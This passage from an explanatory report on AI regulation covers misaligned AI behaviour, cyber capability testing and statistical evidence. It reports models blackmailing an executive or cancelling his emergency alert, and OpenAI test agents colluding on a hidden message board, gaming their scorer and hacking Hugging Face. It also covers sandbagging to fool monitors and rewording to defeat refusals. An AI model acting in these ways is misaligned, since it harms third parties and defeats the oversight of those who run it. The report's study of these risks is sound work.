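| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of them cancelled it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

The scenarios can be criticised as contrived, and Anthropic itself called the lethal one "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would set up current models that way. Researchers built the blackmail scenario to leave the model few alternatives, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The blackmail rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI office assistant would threaten its manager.

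The blackmail rate alone also cannot show why a model sent the threat. The emails supplied both a motive for blackmail and the means to carry it out. A model steering towards its own survival would send the threat, but so might one that was merely continuing the story as such stories usually go. The study does establish that ordinary safety training at five companies had not prevented models from harming a person when circumstances pushed them towards it.

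### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was unplanned and had a real victim, so it is harder to dismiss as contrived. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Over the following days, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

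The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and had the right to remove non-public information from the published report.

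Many of the agents had been given an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness cannot be exploited in about 30–40% of the programs. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

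Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and obtained login credentials and some internal data. This was a failure of social alignment, because the agents harmed a third party, and also of direct alignment, because they broke the rules of their own task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

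### What the agents were trying to achieve

At first the motive seemed obvious. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's early account was that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", without malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, also said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

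METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and reasoned that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating, so they spent days trying to fool the scorer or tamper with it. OpenAI had not included any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

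METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. Most gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
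| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's early account was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

These figures are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the summaries may be too charitable. Written reasons can themselves be misleading, as when the hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions.

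The agents' conduct after they discovered the flags is better evidence of their goal. If they had only wanted answers, they would have had no further reason to attack anyone, whereas agents that wanted a passing score and reasoned that the scorer would reject them had reason to continue. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

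However, the goal of "a passing score" does not explain everything the agents did. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some risked or ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because in their reasoning they treated their own task as already failed or because they had nearly used up their computing budget. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but gave in after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Another deleted an experiment that would have informed the others, because the experiment might have spoiled that agent's own result. The agents pursued partly their own scores and partly the group's, in proportions that METR could not measure.

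As expected from the argument about instrumental goals, the agents sought credentials and wider access, often without any clear idea of how these would help. But the agents that volunteered to end their own runs were not avoiding shutdown. Their aim could still be pursued without them because hundreds of other agents shared it, whereas Claude Opus 4 had no other agents pursuing its aim in the blackmail test.

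### Whether "goal" reads too much into text prediction

Some critics think it is a mistake to talk about an AI system's goals at all. They say that a language model predicts which words come next, and that people who see a purpose in the result are projecting one. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for the underlying view.

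But Korinek and Balwit judge the label "goal" by whether it is useful, and applying it to a pattern of behaviour implies nothing about what happens inside the model. When a driver sees a pedestrian walk up to a crossing, inferring that the pedestrian wants to cross is more useful than calculating the movement of the pedestrian's legs. By the same standard, a robot may count as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when its owner scraps it. A model can accurately be described both as predicting text, which explains how it produces each word, and as pursuing a goal, which summarises the overall pattern of its words and actions.

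The Hugging Face incident strengthens this reply. A single blackmail email could easily be a fragment of a familiar story. But hundreds of agents worked for several days, changing methods whenever one failed while keeping the same goal, and it is much harder to describe that work without mentioning what it was for. A company would have been badly wrong to expect them to stop once they had the flags.

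The critics are right to warn against inferring more than the behaviour supports. The agents' transcripts contain little sign of hostility to people. METR found that they often planned to get round automatic checks but only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. They did not mistake what they were doing for part of the task, since they often noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating a person into giving access. In the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

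It remains uncertain why training produced this behaviour. The main model, which METR estimates accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, was an internal research model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Both qualities are useful on a task that can be done, but on an impossible task, with unfamiliar agents to collaborate with, they could plausibly generalise into what happened in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking and persistence among its lessons for alignment. But OpenAI did not include the origins of the behaviour in the questions it agreed with METR, and the investigators could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. Misgeneralisation is a reasonable explanation, but no outsider has tested it.

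### Whether the real failure was containment

Perhaps the agents' aims matter less than OpenAI's failure to contain them. Commenters on the investigators' findings asked why the company had not run its tests on machines with no internet connection. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging in its report that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. There were many such signals. According to METR, agents gained administrator access to an internal software store on June 26, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI had also chosen to switch off some safeguards against hacking for the test.

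Better containment would probably have protected Hugging Face, but events after the outage suggest that it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI paused several tests, worked on the weakness that the agents had exploited, and on July 6 moved to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the next day a new set of agents was communicating again. Four days after the restart, they were inside Hugging Face. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle".

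In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. These incidents all involved tests, and ExploitGym was an unusually provocative one because it told agents to hack and gave many of them no honest way to succeed. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how agents behave in everyday work.

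However, AI systems are hardest to contain in everyday work. A developer can cut a test machine off from the outside world, but an employer cannot isolate a recruiting agent whose job is to search the internet and write to applicants.

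## How dangerous capabilities arise and are measured

The damage a badly contained agent can do depends on its abilities. The recruiting agent lies about night shifts because lying fills vacancies. It could also raid a rival's database if a customer told it to, or if doing so ever served its own aim. An employer who watched it work for a year might see no sign of that ability.

### A well-behaved model can still be dangerous

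GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its abilities are more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stays within its authorised limits more reliably than Sol and was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Models were given very hard hacking exercises and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber capability.

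OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm in two ways: a malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. Even if Astra really does behave better, better goals address only the unauthorised actions unless the model also refuses malicious requests, and models don't always refuse them. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its restrictions, up from 59% for Sol.

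Refusals offer little protection once somebody has a copy of the model. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it to comply. Weights could be stolen, and some developers publish theirs. Nobody can recall a published model or monitor what people do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two of these open-weight models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

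The same ability also has legitimate uses. In November 2026 OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. An attacker who found those flaws first could have exploited them. This makes a dangerous capability harder to deal with than a bias. No honest employer needs a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, but removing a model's ability to find security flaws would also take it away from defenders such as Mozilla. Developers therefore mostly try to control who can use it.

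### Abilities that nobody asked for

The recruiting agent probably got its ability to raid databases from a model trained to write good code. To repair a faulty program, a model has to find the fault and understand what the program does when it fails, which is also most of what an intruder needs to know. Training that rewards good repairs can therefore produce a capable intruder even if the developer never trained the model on hacking tasks.

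General improvements in training make unintended capabilities more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that recent progress has come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A model that gets better at long chains of reasoning gets better at many things at once, including some its developer did not have in mind. Progress is also uneven. Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture, so a developer cannot safely infer one ability from another.

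Developers therefore find out what a model can do by testing it. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that evaluations over the past few days had shown significant advances. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. Developers also train some models to have dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained that model to find exploitable flaws, but Astra, a general-use model, had reached the same rating as GPT‑6 Cyber two months earlier.

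### Benchmark tasks and expert probing

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can give to every new model. Many of AISI's cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string (the "flag"), as in ExploitGym. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

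AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and uses this to track the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat the faster trend. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The best models now complete nearly all of those six, so the tasks can no longer measure the models' limits.

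A model may also score well because its training data contained the answers, a problem called contamination. When Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 53.5%.

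Experts can also probe a model freely, following up whatever looks promising. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines this practice, called red teaming, as people actively seeking a system's vulnerabilities, limits and opportunities for misuse. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, then combined them into working attacks. Fixed exercises with known answers could not have revealed this ability. However, the results of red teaming depend on who probes the model and for how long. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biology assessment in which the testers received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the model went on sale.

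### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A real intruder has to combine many skills in the right order. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

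Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to results AISI published in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that companies use to measure a model's work.

A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. By December AISI had built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for both models.

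| Results published (2026) | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
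| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, and 6 in 10 with anything from 26% to 88%. In the spring, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10, and that figure later rose to 3 in 10. Luck alone could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but it cannot plausibly explain a change from no successes to 23 in 23 on Zero Energy.

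It is less clear whether a model could do the same to a real company. No human defenders were monitoring either The Last Ones or Zero Energy, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms on The Last Ones. For Zero Energy, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and made a configuration error that gave them more initial access than intended, although they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Haigh also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

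### Why a failed test proves little

AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had too small a budget, poor instructions or the wrong tools. It may also have refused the task or not been trying. Testers call the work of removing these other explanations *elicitation*.

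A token limit alone can cause a test to underestimate a model's capabilities. AISI limits each benchmark attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. On the cyber ranges, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

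A failed test result can quickly go out of date. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, a newer version of the same model completed the test. Failing one test also does not make a model harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face that July.

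A model trained to refuse harmful requests will fail a test of harmful abilities by refusing, even if it has them. Testers therefore ask developers for versions with the safeguards removed, as AISI did for Zero Energy and SecureBio did for its biology tests. This only works if the developer cooperates, which gives regulators a reason to require this access by law.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6.2 Astra to underperform and evade detection, the model could do so without the company's monitors catching it. OpenAI does not claim that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it did see more signs that the model knew it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,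 a post in the newsletter thezvi, argues that people should assume future versions will always know when they are being tested.

A model's failure on a test for a dangerous capability is some evidence that it lacks the capability if skilled testers tried hard to make it succeed. A regulator who reads that a model failed needs to know how large its budget was, whether its safeguards were off, and how long the testers spent on it.

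### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Researchers use a cyber range to measure what a model can do alone. With biological weapons, a person would have to do the laboratory work, so researchers need to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the AI than with the tools they already had. This requires a comparison group without the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and worked alone on five tasks. Three of the tasks together represented the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The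 researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions on how to reach them.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

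Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is so wide that AI could have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the low rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would probably have detected a large effect, but could easily have missed a moderate one.

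Other results suggest that AI may have a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

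The effect was modest even though these models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, or do not know what to ask next. The models also frequently gave incorrect answers on the DNA assembly task. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants may also have failed to get the most out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

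The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, and the paper says it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Trained biologists can better judge a model's answers, so they might gain more. Models have also improved since. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra "highly capable" on its biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. However, benchmarks had failed to predict the novices' results in the trial.

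### How developers turn tests into thresholds

Many developers write frameworks that set out in advance part of how they will respond to a model's test results. These frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger precautions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although some laws now set their own thresholds.

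OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

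Neither condition is defined by a test score, so to decide whether Astra met them, OpenAI combined benchmarks with the judgement of experts who had probed the model. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. In the meantime it delayed parts of the model's development and strengthened its safeguards. It released Astra on September 3 because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

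Several later models have reached the same level. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical on November 5. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology tests for the High and Critical levels.

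Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for interpretation. The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI's launch and found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". When Irregular later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, its 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, Infobae reports. These findings do not contradict OpenAI's rating, because a target can be well defended without being fully hardened. But a company that read the threshold more strictly could have kept Astra at High and avoided a delay. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though it also wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

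### What AI adds to existing tools

Thresholds like OpenAI's describe what a model can do. Critics object that people could already do much of this without one. Textbooks, search engines and hacking tools existed long before language models, and a criminal with money can hire an expert. These critics think regulators should consider only the *marginal risk*, the harm that a model adds to what people could do without it. A model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library adds no marginal risk, even if its test results look alarming.

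Hong and colleagues made the comparison this objection calls for and found no significant difference on their main measure. In cybersecurity, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) uses AISI's April results to calculate that a human expert would complete The Last Ones more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. If so, attackers who could not find an expert would have had the most to gain from the model.

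The cost comparison soon stopped favouring humans. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. This range was harder, and the model had no failures. A human expert may also refuse to commit a crime, or report whoever proposed it, but software with its safeguards removed does neither. An attacker who can afford to run one copy of it can often afford to run fifty.

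The objection also depends on what regulators compare a new model with. If the baseline includes every model already on sale, each release adds little, even when a year of releases adds a lot. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by a few months, so a developer could nearly always argue that something similar will soon be free. Comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The severity of the harm also matters. Making success 1.4 times as likely would be a minor concern for shoplifting but a serious one for a weapon that could start an epidemic.

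These replies show that marginal risk is hard to measure, but none shows that it is the wrong thing to measure. In cybersecurity, the work of measuring it has barely begun. Help Net Security notes that AISI tested what the Astra models could do alone but did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A trial could measure this by having security novices or professionals attack the same network with and without a model. Until someone runs such a trial, a regulator who wants to act on cyber capabilities has to rely on tests of the model alone, and will sometimes restrict a model that adds little to the tools attackers already have.

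## How the three concerns differ in harm, evidence and timing

Biased outputs, unacceptable goals and dangerous capabilities differ in what counts as evidence and in how much harm occurs before the evidence is available. A regulator who suspects that a hiring tool is biased can examine the decisions it has already made, but a regulator worried about a cyberattack on hospitals would prefer to act before an attack happens.

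| | Biased output | Socially unacceptable goal | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fault is a property of | A system's decisions in a particular use | A system's behaviour across many situations | The model, whether or not anyone uses the ability |
| Who suffers | Members of a group that the system judges | Anyone who stands in the way of the goal, sometimes including the operator | Mostly people with no connection to the developer or the user |
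| How the harm is spread | Limited losses for many people | Anything from small deceptions to a large incident | Usually no harm at all, occasionally an enormous amount |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Often in part, with money or a new decision | Depends on what the system did | Often not, and nobody can recall a published model |
| What evidence reveals it | Comparing results between groups | Watching what the system does as circumstances change | Skilled testers trying to make the model succeed |
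| Who can prevent it | The deployer and the developer | Whoever set the goal, or the developer if training produced it | Mainly the developer of the general-purpose model, before release |

### How the harm arrives

The table describes typical cases, with exceptions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a wrong risk score, the defendant cannot get those months back. Biased outputs can also harm people other than those they concern. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt suggests that the spread of biased text generators could worsen political polarisation.

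Bias in hiring or lending usually does its harm gradually. If a hiring tool would wrongly reject 10,000 people over two years, an employer who notices after six months can spare most of them. An attack that shuts down a power grid would do much of its damage before anyone could respond, and an engineered virus would keep spreading after everyone knew about it. Waiting for proof therefore risks much more harm with dangerous capabilities than with bias.

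Kolt thinks companies and lawmakers both neglect this kind of harm. Companies do not pay for damage spread across society, and they are under pressure to outpace competitors. Lawmakers tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt therefore recommends that governments give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing a rule's costs and benefits. But almost any rule looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is bad enough, so a government that follows this advice still needs some evidence of how likely the disaster is.

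### How many decisions it takes to find a bias

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of younger applicants for interview and 40% of older ones. The ratio is 0.8, exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. An auditor who looked at thirty applicants from each group could not tell whether the gap was real, because chance often produces gaps of that size in such small samples.

Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. These two choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to a standard formula for *n*, the number of people the auditor needs in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates:

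n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor needs about 385 people per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number, so detecting a gap between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 people per group. Detecting a gap between 50% and 48% takes about 9,800.

A large employer may receive 770 applications in a month. A small firm that receives 100 a year, half of them from older people, would need nearly eight years to receive that many. The company that sells the tool could combine the records of many small customers, but each customer writes its own adverts and instructions, and both can affect a language model's bias.

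While data accumulates on 385 older applicants, the tool will deny about 38 of them an interview that they would have received at the younger group's rate. That harm is real, but small enough that a society can reasonably decide to let a hiring tool operate, watch its results, and correct it. The auditor also does not have to predict anything, because the evidence comes from the tool's ordinary work.

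### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often an AI agent does something seriously harmful, such as breaking into another company's network during an ordinary task. If testers run the agent 1,000 times and it never does, it might still do so too rarely for the test to detect.

If the agent misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So 1,000 clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. An agent at that limit would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses, and a popular product can reach a million uses quickly.

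The true rate could also be zero. Testers cannot tell from these results whether the agent would never attack anyone or would do so thousands of times. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure.

Whether a limit of 3 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the failure. It would be excellent for a tool that occasionally sends an applicant the wrong interview time. For failures that could kill people, other industries demand far lower rates. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a critical aviation function such as flight control must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per working hour. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Aviation authorities therefore also control how engineers write and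 check the software, which they can do because ordinary code follows steps that a person can trace. Nobody can yet trace the workings of a large neural network in the same way.

Levy and Perl also point out that no major framework for regulating AI gives a number for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set this number and the range of situations it covers. A statistical test would then establish an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to its internal workings. This would at least separate the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical question of whether a product meets the standard.

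The proposal suits some failures better than others. The statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend measures how a system copes with random disturbances, such as noise in a camera image, and they exclude deliberate attacks from it. But a criminal who wants a model's help does not choose requests at random. If a model wrongly complies with 3 in 1,000 differently worded requests, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in wording.

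### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. This is reasonable for a CV-scoring program but much less safe for an AI agent, because advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good test results don't predict how it will behave when working for customers.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 1,000 clean runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise the test. A hundred clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so the agent could still fail about 30,000 times in a million real uses. If it had recognised none of the tests, the 1,000 clean runs would have lowered that limit to about 3,000. If it recognises every test, even a billion clean runs would leave its behaviour outside tests unknown.

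A model could recognise every test and still behave just as well outside tests. But its test results would be identical to those of a model that behaves well only when tested.

A model's ability to recognise a test weakens evidence about its goals more than evidence about bias or dangerous capabilities. A regulator can avoid the problem altogether when checking for bias by using the tool's decisions about real applicants. A successful attack in a test proves that a model has a dangerous capability, even if the model recognised the test. No single result settles what goal a system has, because the system may behave differently in situations that testers have not thought of.

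Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and some researchers look inside the model or in its written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test. Records of real use avoid this problem and are probably the best evidence about goals, but they reveal a bad goal only after the system has started to act on it with real people. Regulators can limit the damage by requiring companies to start with few users and low stakes, and to report incidents early.

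### Whether to wait for evidence

Some people conclude that governments should wait for better evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. Bommasani and colleagues want risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Their caution is sensible, because a government that acts on speculation can burden a useful technology for years to prevent something that was never going to happen.

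Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is lopsided, because researchers study what they can measure, and harms that have happened before leave more to measure than harms that have not. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this good record. By the same calculation as for the AI agent, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

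The evidence on bias is also lopsided. Casper and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but the model still associates different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Some people also remain unconvinced despite a long record of research on bias. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, who dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

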